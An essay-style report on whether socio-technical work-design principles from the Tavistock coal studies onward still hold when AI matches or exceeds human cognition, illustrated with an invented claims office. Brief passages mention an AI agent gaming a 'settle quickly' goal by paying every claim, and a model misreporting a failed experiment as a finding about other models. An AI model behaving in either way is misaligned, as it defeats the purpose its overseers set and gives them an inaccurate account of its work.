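# Should the principles of work-system design change when machines match or exceed human cognitive performance?

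## The design principles and the human work they were built on

In socio-technical design, designers plan the technology and the organisation of human work together. The approach began around 1950 with research in British coal mines by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which a group of therapists and researchers had founded in London in 1946. In *Socio-Technical Design*, Mumford traces it to the founders' wish to use in industry the group methods that had helped soldiers return to civilian life. The approach later spread to textile mills, oil refineries and car plants. It is used to design work systems, which consist of the people and machines that carry out a process to produce something for someone. A coal face is a work system, and so is an insurer's claims department.

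Over the following decades, researchers in this tradition drew up lists of principles for designing work systems. They wrote most of these principles when people did the thinking and machines did what people had set them to do. Machines now match or exceed people at a growing range of cognitive tasks, so deciding which principles still hold requires knowing why people adopted them.

### The coal face

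Before mechanisation, miners worked in small teams. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* describes this "hand-got" method, in which each team dug coal from a short face and the men formed strong social bonds. Eric Trist, a founder of sociotechnical research, writes in his history of the field, *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), that each team took responsibility for the entire cycle of work and largely ran itself.

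Mechanisation brought the longwall, a much longer face with a conveyor running along it. In the Durham pits that the institute studied later, a unit had two faces of 80 yards each. The work followed a three-shift cycle in which every job depended on how well other men had done the one before it. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, and other men cleared the cut, drilled and blasted. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal on to the conveyor and set roof supports. Pullers then moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

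Managers gave each man a single task in this cycle and left coordination to supervisors, whose control, according to Trist, became coercive. By 1949 productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back that year to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had worked. In the Haighmoor seam he found groups of men who swapped roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. Output was high, and accidents and absence were low. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men had proposed how to staff it. They told Trist and Bamforth that they had adapted their habits from the days when coal was mined by hand to the new conditions. Some later accounts put this first study in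 Durham.

The regional board of the National Coal Board did not want attention drawn to the Haighmoor groups, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of them in print. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article, usually treated as the founding document of the field, therefore describes the failure of conventional longwall working and omits the Haighmoor groups, whose success had prompted the inquiry.

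The two men concluded from the Haighmoor that technology leaves an organisational choice. The same machinery can go with different ways of arranging people, and some of those ways work much better than others. The board replied that self-governing groups might do well on short faces but could never run a longwall. Trist, Higgin and colleagues tested that claim in Durham. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, they compared two longwall units in the same seam with the same cutting technology. One was conventional. In the other, which they called composite, the men had formed a single team that shared all the tasks and one pay packet.

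| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separate groups, each with its own pay | 14 | 1 |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

Only 7 points of the 32 percent came from unavoidable causes, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers left an average of 11 percent of the coal on the face, and the pullers had to clear it before they could start. Nobody objected, because the extra work was paid. On the composite face, any extra work a man left fell to his own team.

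It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the organisation, because the composite face had thicker coal and better haulage. The conventional unit produced 67 percent of its face's potential output and the composite 95 percent, without adjusting for haulage, and Trist later gave the Durham gain in output as 25 percent. Pay also differed. Joint output determined 42 percent of the composite team's possible earnings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of self-government from that of a shared bonus. This weakens the case for crediting autonomy alone much more than it weakens the claim about organisational choice, because the board had said that such a team could not run a longwall at all, and this one ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut.

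The Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it did not act on them. Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that miners' group autonomy outlasted a series of new machines and payment systems. It disappeared when management imposed full automation, with surveillance that made the men's work visible from outside.

### The principles and their reasons

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the institute's findings into nine principles in 1976 and revised them in 1987. The organisational psychologist Chris Clegg published another set in 2000. All of these principles rest on **joint optimisation**, the idea that designers should seek the best combined result from the technology and the social organisation rather than settle one first and make the other fit. Trist and Bamforth had spoken of a good match between the two. Their colleague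 Fred Emery recast the idea in the 1960s because he saw the two as different in kind. Equipment follows the laws of nature, while people have purposes of their own, and neither can make the product without the other. The result therefore depends on both choices together, and a designer who picks the best machine and then the best organisation for it can miss the best combination. This happened with the conventional longwall, where the equipment was better but a third of the working day was lost.

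**Minimal critical specification** means specifying what is essential about how work is done, and no more. Mumford notes that people often read the principle as giving a group clear objectives and letting it choose the method. One reason for the principle was that experts who settle the details early tend to design around their own assumptions and convenience, as *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) points out. The other was that Cherns wanted to leave room for later job-holders and unforeseen events, as STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains.

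A variance is a deviation or disturbance in the work that affects the result, such as a band of stone in a coal seam or a form with a page missing. Under the principle of **control at source**, the people doing the work handle a variance where it arises instead of passing it up to a supervisor or along to the next group. Trist argued that a group whose members can help each other and change places can control a wider range of variances than the same individuals could if each answered separately to somebody outside. The Tavistock researchers made this into a method in which analysts list the variances that matter most for output and cost, then draw up a table showing how far the people in the system control each one.

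The principle of **whole tasks** is to design around a complete piece of work and the group that does it, rather than around single jobs. Emery contrasted two ways of giving an organisation spare capacity. It can keep many simple, replaceable parts, such as unskilled workers in narrow jobs who cost little to train. Or it can give each person more skills than the day's work requires, so that they can regroup when conditions change. Cherns called this second arrangement multifunctionality. It makes the organisation more adaptable but costs more in training, so the case for it is strongest where work is unpredictable.

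**Boundary location** concerns where one group's work stops and another's begins. Cherns wanted boundaries to fall at natural breaks in the process, such as where the technology changes, and to leave people free to share what they know. On the Durham face, the boundaries between the fourteen groups cut through a continuous cycle, and each group behaved as though the cycle ended with its own task.

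**Information and power** should go to those who must act. In a bureaucratic firm, management receives the figures on a team's efficiency, and the team may get them late or never. Cherns wanted the team to get them first. His revised list also covers the authority to command resources. A team needs both, because it cannot use its authority without good information and can only report the problems it sees if it has no access to the budget.

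**Participation** appears in Cherns's lists as compatibility, the principle that the design process must fit its aims. If the aim is an organisation in which people take part in decisions, they must take part in designing their own jobs. The early studies also gave a practical reason for participation. When the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice visited a textile mill in Ahmedabad in 1953, he only mentioned, through an interpreter, the idea of a group of workers looking after a group of looms. The weavers came back the next day with a worked-out scheme. It lasted for decades in the automatic loomsheds, and the weavers stayed committed to it despite threats from political agitators.

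The principle of **incompletion** is that design never finishes. New demands keep arriving, so the people in a work system have to go on rethinking its structure.

The two versions of Cherns's list differ in a few places. Mumford gives the 1976 version, and Herrmann (2024) gives the later one in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-Centered AI*.

| Principle | Cherns 1976 | Cherns 1987 |
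|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compatibility | Compatibility |
| Minimal critical specification | Yes | Yes |
| Control at source | "Socio-technical criterion" | "Variance control" |
| Whole tasks, many skills | Multifunctionality | Multifunctionality |
| Boundary location | Yes | Yes |
| Information to those who act | Yes | Yes |
| Power and authority | No separate entry | Yes |
| Support congruence | Yes | Yes |
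| Design and human values | Yes | No separate entry |
| Transitional organisation | No separate entry | Yes |
| Incompletion | Yes | Yes |

Support congruence means that the surrounding organisation, including how managers behave, must reinforce the conduct that the design calls for. Trist described a very large organisation, studied by his research centre, that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, of which only two still existed. Layoffs had broken up some of the teams, but a main cause was lack of support from the wider organisation, regardless of what the teams had earned. The entry on human values lists what a good job offers: reasonable demands, a chance to learn, some decisions of one's own, social support, a link between work and life outside it, and a desirable future. Transitional organisation covers the arrangements for moving from the old system to the new one.

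Cherns mostly described a good work organisation, while the seven "meta-principles" that McKay and colleagues reproduce from Clegg describe the activity of designing. According to Clegg, design is systemic, involves choices, depends on values and mindsets, and is socially shaped. It continues as a social process long after the first plans, and it has no single best answer. It should also serve the needs of the business, its users and their managers, a more commercial aim than Cherns usually expressed. Clegg also treated the division of tasks between humans and machines as a design decision in its own right, an important difference here because none of Cherns's headings mentions it.

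### Executing work and regulating it

Researchers in the Netherlands and Flanders developed a version of the tradition that starts from the division of labour. Govers and van Amelsvoort (2023), in *A theoretical essay on socio-technical systems design thinking*, set out the five principles of this "Lowlands" school:

1. Reduce complexity by dividing work into parallel flows, each serving customers with similar needs from start to finish, in place of specialised departments that handle a slice of everything.
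2. Keep to a human scale: teams of 8 to 10 people, communities of 40 to 50, units of up to 200.
3. Let teams organise themselves and coordinate directly with one another.
4. Keep a hierarchy in which each level adds something, whether operational, tactical or strategic.
5. Make technology, facilities and procedures fit the organisation, and specify them as little as possible.

In their example, a builder would run house renovations and hospital construction as two small organisations, each with its own complete process. This clearly overlaps with Cherns, but the school adds a sharp distinction between executing work and regulating it. Executing means doing the task itself. Regulating means keeping the work on course (coordinating, monitoring and dealing with interference) and organising it (setting norms, planning and improving). A clerk is executing when she decides a claim, and regulating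 when she notices that one repair shop's invoices are always wrong and changes how the team checks them.

Bureaucracies separate the two and give regulation to managers and staff departments. The Lowlands school wants the same people to do both, partly because of a model by Robert Karasek, who studied stress at work. In Karasek's model, high demands produce strain when people have little control over their work and learning when they have a lot. Govers and van Amelsvoort equate Karasek's "control" with regulation, so they believe that taking regulation out of a job directly harms the person who does it. They have also revised the school's sequence of design steps to include digital technology from the start.

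### What the principles assume about machines

These principles rest on a view of machines that the early researchers had no need to defend. A coal-cutting machine does not judge whether the roof is safe, learn from yesterday's roof fall or negotiate with the next shift. *Socio-Technical Systems*, a chapter of guidelines for designers, makes this view explicit. It defines technical systems by a reliable and predictable link between what the user puts in and what comes out. People then have to do the judging, learning and negotiating because nothing else in the system can.

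Experience with automation supported this for a long time. When the Tavistock researchers studied chemical plants and power stations in the late 1950s, they found that the worker stood outside the technology, interpreting and adjusting it. Trist wrote that such a worker had become the manager of a work system. Machines now handled the materials, and the work left to people had become more mental.

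That pattern no longer holds reliably. Govers and van Amelsvoort observe that digital technology is moving into regulation as well as execution, and that in some areas AI already controls processes better than people do. This involves two separate changes, which discussions of AI at work often treat as one.

One is that machines behave more like people. They converse, adapt to the person in front of them, take initiative and work towards a goal without instructions for each step. Govers and van Amelsvoort borrow a scale from the management scholar Thomas Malone, in which a computer may serve as a tool, assistant, peer or manager. Their example of a peer is a system that receives an insurance claim through an app and pays it within seconds if the claim falls within set limits. The scale describes the machine's role in relation to people and does not measure how well the system decides claims.

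The other change is that machines perform better than people. This doesn't require human-like behaviour, since calculators surpassed every clerk at arithmetic decades ago without it. Nor does human-like behaviour guarantee good performance. A fluent chatbot can apologise, ask sensible questions and still misread the policy.

The principles rest on different reasons, so different kinds of machine challenge them. Emery's case for joint optimisation depends on people and equipment being different in kind, so a machine that behaves like a colleague challenges it even if it is mediocre at the job. Control at source depends on the people nearest a problem being able to deal with it, so a silent but more accurate machine is the greater challenge to that principle.

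### An invented claims office

To put numbers on these questions, this report uses the example of an invented insurance claims office, with invented figures and machines. The office must decide whether to pay or refuse 1,000 claims a day. Its staff also talk to claimants by telephone to explain a decision, ask for a missing document or listen to someone whose kitchen has burned down.

In socio-technical terms, the office is a single work system whose product is a settled claim. Its variances include missing papers, ambiguous policy wording, fraud and error. Execution includes deciding claims and answering calls, while regulation includes setting the standard of proof for a water-damage claim and deciding who takes over when the queue grows.

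The two kinds of work also help distinguish the two changes in machines. Someone can later check a pay-or-refuse decision against the policy and the facts, so a machine could become better than the staff at making these decisions without speaking to anyone. A telephone call depends partly on conduct, and a machine might handle one much as a person would but still get claims wrong. The calls also feed the decisions. For example, a claimant who mentions that the pipe had been leaking since March supplies a fact that changes the correct decision.

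## Which principles depend on people being the better thinkers

A designer can test each principle by imagining a machine that does every cognitive task in the claims office better than the best person there, from reading a policy to judging whether a caller is lying, and asking whether the reason for the principle would still hold. The designer can then drop any part of the principle that rested on a failed reason and keep the rest, because the remaining reasons hold however able the machine is.

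The supposition is deliberately extreme, but it assumes less than it seems to. A machine that thinks better than people can still lack a fact that nobody gave it. It still makes some mistakes and may cost more than a clerk. Its skill at deciding claims also doesn't determine what the office should count as a good decision.

Most of the reasons behind the principles fall into five kinds.

| Reason | The claim behind it | If machines were better at every cognitive task |
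|---|---|---|
| Human superiority | People do the task better than anything else could | Fails |
| Local knowledge | The person on the spot has facts that nobody else has | Stands until the facts reach the machine |
| Human welfare | The work affects the people who do it and the people it serves | Stands while there are such people |
| Accountability | Somebody must explain and justify the decision to a person or body that can impose consequences | Stands, because accuracy does not make a machine answerable |
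| Limits of foresight | No designer can anticipate everything | Weakens, because a better forecaster misses less, but does not disappear |

A single principle can rest on several of these, so the test often changes who or what the principle applies to but rarely rules it out entirely.

### Control at source

Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, give three arguments for letting people control their own work, only one of which concerns variances. Control lets people manage the demands on them, which reduces stress. It makes work more meaningful, which raises motivation and lowers absence and turnover. It also lets people handle variances at source, which saves time.

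For the last argument they cite a 1990 study in which Toby Wall, Chris Clegg and others compared two ways of running advanced manufacturing machines. In one, operators dealt with problems themselves, and in the other they only monitored the machines and left problems to specialists. Operator control produced better performance and higher well-being, especially where variances were common. The specialists presumably understood the equipment better, so the result suggests that being at the machine mattered more than having greater expertise. But both arrangements relied on people to solve the problems, so the study can't show how a person on the spot would compare with a machine on the spot.

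The test applies to each reason separately. We are assuming that machines think at least as well as people, so human superiority no longer holds as a reason. The clerk nearest a doubtful claim is therefore no longer the best judge of it just because she is a person.

Local knowledge is different, because it can favor people even when the machine is the better thinker. In an invented example, the claims office's staff decide 92 percent of claims correctly, and the machine would decide 96 percent correctly if it had the same facts. In 100 of the day's 1,000 claims, the fact that matters comes up only on the telephone, as with the leaking pipe, and nobody enters it in the file. Without it, the machine gets only half of those 100 claims right. It decides 864 of the other 900 correctly, for a total of 914, while the staff manage 920. If somebody records the calls in the file, or the machine takes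 them itself, its total rises to 960 and the staff lose their advantage. Local knowledge is therefore a reason to put the decision where the facts are, or to move the facts. It gives people a claim to the decision only while they hold facts that the machine lacks.

The welfare reason still holds. If Karasek was right about strain, a clerk who must calm angry callers about decisions she cannot change will suffer even if every decision is correct. The accountability reason also holds, since a clerk who has to justify a refusal needs some power to change it. Parker and Grote later worked with Kevin Crowston on a theory of how control and accountability should fit together.

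Handling variances where they arise is therefore still good advice, but having the people doing the work handle them needs a new defence. A designer who still wants this should argue from the clerk's welfare or accountability instead of promising fewer errors.

### Minimal critical specification

The main reason for specifying little was that designers cannot foresee what people will face later. A machine that plans better than any human designer would foresee more, but it still could not know in January that a court will rule in June on what "sudden damage" means, because the ruling does not exist yet. Foresight is limited by the situation as much as by the designer's mind, so superior intelligence only partly removes the limit.

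A machine's speed may weaken the principle more than its foresight does. A firm that needs a year to redesign its procedures has good reason to leave gaps in them. If a machine can rewrite the procedures overnight, the firm can specify them tightly and correct mistakes the next day, at least where a day of wrong decisions does little harm. But staff then have to relearn their work whenever the machine changes it, and they lose small freedoms that looser procedures allowed, such as choosing which files to take first. These objections concern staff welfare, and they hold however good the new procedures are.

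Giving this freedom to a machine raises a further difficulty. Managers could leave the method to a team of miners because every miner knew, without written instructions, not to save time by leaving the roof unsupported. Suppose the claims office hands its queue to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, and tells it only to settle claims quickly. The agent could satisfy that instruction by paying every claim immediately. How much managers need to specify for a machine depends on how reliably it stays within unstated limits, and a high score at deciding claims is weak evidence of that reliability.

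### Participation

The Ahmedabad weavers worked out their own loom groups overnight from a hint. They may have been the best available designers, since they knew the looms and one another. A machine better at every cognitive task could design better groups, and the weavers could tell it who worked well with whom.

The weavers' commitment is harder to replace. Nobody at the mill tested whether they would have kept to their scheme for so long if a machine had given them the identical plan, and the practical case for participation depends partly on the answer.

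Participation also has value apart from its results. A machine might correctly predict which shift pattern each clerk would choose, but the clerks would still not have chosen it. Herrmann makes a related point about oversight, that people may accept some inefficiency to stay in control because exercising control can be a value in itself. The test can show that this reason holds, but a designer has to decide separately how much delay or expense it justifies.

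The same procedure gives mixed results for the other principles on Cherns's lists.

| Principle | Reason that fails | Reason that stands |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, many skills | People regroup better than machines when conditions change | Varied work is better for those who do it, and someone who has seen the whole claim can explain it |
| Boundary location | People coordinate best across neighbouring tasks | Facts still go missing at handovers, including those between people and machines |
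| Information and power to those who act | Staff make the best use of the figures | Nobody can answer for results they cannot see or change |
| Support congruence | None | Pay and managers' behaviour still affect what people do |
| Incompletion | Only people notice when a design has stopped working | Circumstances change after every design |

### Keeping the principles and revising them

Parker and Grote defend joint optimisation, calling it "as valid as it was" in the early days. They argue that technology usually automates tasks rather than whole jobs. In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations included some tasks that AI could take over, but that none consisted entirely of such tasks. In radiology, a machine may read the image, but somebody still orders the X-ray, positions the patient, talks to the family and sends the bill. Designers must still plan these tasks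 jointly with the machine's work so that they fit together. Parker and Grote add that the same technology can improve jobs in one organisation and spoil them in another, depending on managers' choices, much as Trist and Bamforth concluded from the Haighmoor.

Their argument depends on what people did better than machines in 2018, and that keeps changing. Sending a bill was always open to automation, and talking to the family is more open to it than it looked. But the conclusion is stronger than the argument for it, because joint optimisation requires only that people and machines affect each other's results, and people can do that without being best at anything. A clerk who stays because the law requires a human signature still needs time, information and a reason to pay attention, and the machine's design affects all three. The principle would stop applying to staff only if they left the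 process altogether, and it would still apply to claimants.

Herrmann treats the principles as more provisional. He and his colleagues had earlier reduced the literature to eight "heuristics", or rules of thumb, arguing that principles can be only tentatively valid while information technology changes so fast. They drew 173 items from 17 papers, grouped them into 13 categories and checked the categories against 306 problems from 13 real cases in fields such as health care and manufacturing. Only one of those cases involved problems with AI, so Herrmann went through 18 papers on guidelines for human-centred AI and added what the heuristics lacked.

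| Heuristic | What Herrmann adds for AI |
|---|---|
| Visibility and feedback | People can see which contributions came from AI, experiment with it and ask colleagues to explain it |
| Flexibility | Teams decide whether and when to use AI, and can interrupt it briefly without halting everything |
| Communication | Everyone can tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine |
| Information exchange | Users can trace an output to its sources, and models hide no personal data |
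| Balance of effort and benefit | Supervising AI counts as effort, and people must get something for it |
| Compatibility | The organisation helps people acquire the skills that AI demands, and people and AI learn from each other |
| Efficient allocation of tasks | The cost of AI includes training, retraining and control, and staff can still see what the work is for |
| Supportive technology | Users can take over, start retraining and find the data that caused an error |

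Many of these additions assume that AI is fallible, as Herrmann does when he recommends organisational practices to compensate for its shortcomings. Those additions lose some of their force under the test, because a machine that makes fewer errors leaves less to compensate for. The entries on effort and on knowing whether one is talking to a person keep almost all of their force.

He also finds that socio-technical designers have concentrated on people inside the work system and paid too little attention to fairness towards those outside it. Considering both groups could change whether a clerk or a machine should decide claims. Human welfare includes the clerk's interest in deciding claims herself, which favours leaving them with her, but also the claimant's interest in a correct decision, which may favour the machine.

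Herrmann (2026), in *Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies the approach to predictive maintenance, or forecasting when equipment will need repair. Ten patterns drawn from cases in that field describe how to build AI into how an organisation communicates and makes decisions, rather than treat it only as a tool. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, reach a similar position. They think human-centred AI has achieved little in practice because it lacks socio-technical thinking, and they propose an updated set of principles to supply it.

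### New principles for human-robot teams

Ang, Sankaran and Liu, in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* (2025), go further than revising the older principles. They argue that these principles were based on the assumption that technology stayed much the same while in use and that people did the adapting. They study teams in which people and intelligent robots share a workspace and depend on each other's work. In these teams, both people and robots learn, so a robot may behave differently in June than it did when a worker trained with it in January, and the two may develop habits that nobody designed.

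They keep 26 existing principles, with modifications, and add eight, making 34. A shorter list of twelve, with all eight new principles and four old ones, appears in STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system* (2026). This handout, written for an online panel held with the Tavistock Institute in June 2026, adapts the principles from robots to AI more generally.

| Principle in the list of twelve | New or old | In brief |
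|---|---|---|
| Adaptive autonomy | New | Adjust how much people and machines decide as the task and its risks change |
| Agility and future thinking | New | Follow the technology and prepare for what is coming |
| Unpredictability management | New | Provide oversight and ways to intervene when AI behaves unexpectedly |
| Cognitive workload | New | Reduce the mental burden on people |
| Ethical considerations | New | Build in consent, safety and a fair distribution of risks |
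| Collaborative sensemaking | New | Help people and machines understand each other's roles and abilities |
| Transparency and explainability | New | Let people see why the AI decided as it did |
| Trustworthiness | New | Design for trust between people, and between people and machines in both directions |
| Joint optimisation | Old | Develop human and machine abilities together |
| Participation | Old | Involve workers, users and developers throughout |
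| Multidisciplinarity | Old | Bring several kinds of expertise to the design |
| Boundary controls | Old | Design the points where people and machines exchange information |

A principle sometimes keeps its old wording while the reason for it changes. For Ang and colleagues, joint optimisation means combining the strengths of people and machines so that the team outperforms either alone. Their examples of human strengths include handling uncertainty, perception, empathy, creativity and problem-solving. Nearly all of these are cognitive, so this version of the principle depends on people being better than machines at some kinds of thinking. Emery's version required only that people be different from the equipment and necessary to the result. A designer could keep Emery's principle and still find that no combination of clerk and machine outperforms the machine alone.

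Minimal critical specification, one of the 26 principles on the longer list, is also in tension with unpredictability management, under which developers prepare for robots that do surprising things. The less a developer prescribes, the more room there is for surprises. Adaptive autonomy is supposed to settle how much freedom a robot gets from moment to moment, but the principle does not specify who makes the adjustment. If the robot is the better judge of risk, the test suggests that it should set its own autonomy, which most people would want to resist on grounds of accountability.

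One aspect of trustworthiness that Ang and colleagues include is whether the team can trust its human members to judge and decide. It fits the case of superior machines unusually well. There was no reason to include it in earlier lists, since the people did the judging.

The 34 principles are based on expert opinion. The three researchers observed robot design work over three years and then debated which principles fitted. They say the principles need extensive practical testing, and nothing so far shows that teams designed using these principles do better than teams designed using Cherns's nine.

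### Mortimore's non-human knowledge workers

All these positions keep people at the centre of the design. Mortimore (2024), who works at a United States Navy research centre, thinks this is a mistake. In *Moving beyond human‑centric organizational designs*, he observes that many firms are disappointed with what they get from AI. He suspects the cause is an assumption shared by every major school of organisation theory, that people do the work and technical systems are the tools they use.

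According to this argument, if a person always uses the machine as a tool, managers will design each task for a person, allowing for limited attention, fatigue, working hours and how much one person can take in. A machine that performs part of the task then works within the same allowances, although it doesn't need them, so the organisation pays for a capable machine and gets roughly human performance.

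He proposes to treat some machines as "non-human knowledge workers" and to count them among the members of the organisation who turn its inputs into outputs. Such a machine has four attributes:

- It can process information at least as well as some of the human workers, though matching the junior ones is enough.
- It does mostly knowledge work, such as making decisions for the organisation. The same machine doing largely standardised work in a car plant would not qualify.
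- It has charge of a whole task, in the sense of a major function such as coordinating resources, and not just one activity within it.
- It is part of the organisation's structure, to the point that its human colleagues have little choice about dealing with it.

Mortimore's main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose system he describes as a boss. It responds to customers, assigns trips, influences where drivers go, sets fares and pay, and continuously assesses drivers. He says such systems also suspend and dismiss people. No human dispatcher could keep track of a whole city's orders like this, and he argues that Uber benefits from a boss that doesn't tire.

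Mortimore's argument is partly right, and the five reasons help to show which part. Some features of work systems exist only because people have limits. One is the Lowlands rule of 8 to 10 people to a team, and there is no obvious reason to apply it to a group of programs. The invented claims office might send only its largest claims for a second reading because staff time is expensive. A machine could read every claim twice at any hour, and an office that kept the old threshold out of habit would be doing what Mortimore describes. But the same office may also promise that anyone refused a payment can talk to a person with the power to reverse the decision. That rule exists for the claimant and for accountability rather than to make up for the clerk's fatigue, so a faster machine gives no reason to drop it. Mortimore's phrase "human-centric" covers both rules, so his argument against the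 threshold seems to apply to the promise too.

Mortimore does not show that organisations perform better when they abandon human-centred design. He has no performance data of his own, and he doesn't compare firms that made the change with firms that didn't. His explanation fits the disappointing returns, but so do the more familiar ones he mentions, such as weak commitment from executives, poorly chosen pilot projects and too little training. Uber is a poor test too. Mortimore says that its system enables it to outperform its competitors, but he lists Lyft, a direct competitor, among the firms that use the same kind of system, so any advantage Uber has over Lyft must come at least partly from something else.

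It also matters who gains. Mortimore measures success by organisational performance and value for stakeholders. He treats the drivers as members of the organisation but gives no figures for their pay, stress or turnover, which research on algorithmic management examines. He notes that they have little if any control over their dealings with the system, and that it knows far more than they do. He counts both as signs of successful integration. Cherns would have seen a breach of the principle that information should go first to those who act on it. The example shows at most that a firm can organise itself around a machine and prosper. It leaves open whether the drivers would be better or worse off with the same dispatching software but more information and more say.

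Burton, Obel and Håkonsson (2024), in *Expanding the organizational design space*, also want machines to be eligible as bosses, but they make the choice depend on circumstances. They distinguish four types of AI boss, according to how the AI learns in use and how easily people can understand its decisions, and match each type with a leadership style and a form of organisation. They argue that machines are good at administering rules, processing large amounts of data and predicting from past patterns, while people are better where the situation is uncertain and calls for judgement or creativity. This position is more careful than Mortimore's but holds up less well under the test, because it justifies human bosses by their better thinking in uncertain situations. If machines overtook people there too, Burton and colleagues would need another reason to keep a human boss.

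### The business case for human-centric organising

*The business case for human-centric organizing*, published in the journal *Strategic Organization* in December 2025, makes an economic argument against Mortimore's conclusion. Its author is almost certainly Phanish Puranam, a professor of strategy at the business school INSEAD. The paper defends human-centred design without arguing that people are good at their jobs. It defines an organisation as human-centric to the extent that people find it attractive to belong to at a given level of pay. People value more than money in a job, so an employer who takes the other benefits away has to pay higher wages, spend more on supervision or accept that staff will do less beyond the minimum.

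In *AI in organisations*, an interview by Deiber (2025), Puranam named those other benefits as competence, autonomy and connection with other people, and described how AI can damage each of them. Software that divides work into separate pieces and coordinates them leaves people with little contact with each other. Better algorithms can reduce the skill a job needs, and constant tracking takes away autonomy. AI can also help, such as by pointing out when two colleagues are talking past each other, or by teaching a skill that people keep when they work without it. Puranam attributes the difference to how managers deploy the technology.

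Suppose a new system saves the claims office £150,000 a year but makes the work so isolated that each of its 50 staff would want £2,000 more a year to stay. Compensating them would cost £100,000, leaving a net saving of £50,000. Mortimore's account leaves this cost out. A manager who sees only the £150,000 will choose this system over one that saves £120,000 and leaves the jobs as they were, even though the second would be more profitable.

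The business case shrinks as the employer needs to keep fewer people. If the office needs only 10 staff, compensating them costs £20,000, and the more isolating system becomes the profitable choice. *The Business Case for Human-Centric Organizing* therefore depends on its openly stated premise that human capital is likely to remain indispensable despite advances in algorithms.

In *The Future of Organizations Is Bionic for Now*, an extract from his 2025 book *Re-Humanize*, Puranam concedes that machines may eventually surpass people at everything, because he regards the mind as an information processor and sees no physical barrier to building a better one. He nevertheless expects organisations to need people for decades. One of his arguments is that logic, abstraction, analogy and empathy are at best beginning to appear in machines. For logic and abstraction at least, that was out of date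 by the end of 2026. Another is that brains use far less energy. He estimates that a brain has used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours by the age of 25, while training the language model GPT-3 took about a million, as much as 400 such brains. But a firm can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas it has to educate every new employee from the beginning. A fair comparison would also include the energy needed to run the copies.

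Puranam's better argument is that people can be useful even when they perform worse than an algorithm, provided they know things it doesn't. This is the local knowledge reason again. In the claims office, the clerk who heard about the leaking pipe improves the result only until somebody gives the machine the same fact. Puranam thinks the difference will last, because each person gathers a lifetime of sights, sounds and encounters that no machine has shared. That may hold for a loss adjuster who has walked through hundreds of flooded kitchens, but it is less convincing for a clerk who knows a case from the same file the machine reads.

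Puranam also gives a reason for keeping people that does not depend on such an advantage. He writes that people are a group-living species and may want to go on working in organisations. He reports that researchers studying guaranteed basic income find that people want to belong to and work in organisations even when they do not need the money. He sets this reason aside because he wants to show that goals such as profit are enough to justify keeping people. Under the test, though, it is the more durable of the two justifications, because it does not weaken as machines improve. But it does not explain why an employer should pay for the arrangement, and an employer that no longer needs its staff may decline to.

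## Finding out who performs best: people, the machine or both together

An office that is about to buy a machine needs to know whether it performs better than the staff, and at which tasks. Published test scores seldom settle this, because they usually measure a machine working alone on tasks other than the office's own. The office will probably combine the machine with its staff, and a clerk who checks the machine's decisions can improve them or make them worse.

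### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a marking scheme, that researchers use to compare AI models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why a high score may not mean a model can do a job well: many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people, many cover only work that is easy to mark, and developers sometimes train a model specifically for the test.

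The three work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tried leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then treated these failures as a finding about the models.

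Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. But an all-or-nothing standard can also favour the machine. Epoch dropped one task, drawing basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step.

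The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates how long a task AI can complete by timing people on the same tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for somebody new to the project, such as a new hire or a contractor. An experienced clerk who knows the policy wording by heart is harder to outperform.

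In breast screening, whether AI outperforms radiologists can depend on how they are compared. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a review of sixteen studies. Some were reader studies, in which radiologists interpret images that researchers have assembled. In these studies, AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81 on standard mammograms, on a scale where 1 means separating cancers perfectly from healthy cases and 0.5 means guessing. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings for consecutive women in screening programmes, the two performed about equally. Radiologists in a reader study work outside their normal routine, which may explain part of the difference.

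### How uneven performance is

Researchers call a model "jagged" when it does expert work on some tasks and fails at others that most people find simple. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) ask developers to measure this unevenness directly and describe each model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

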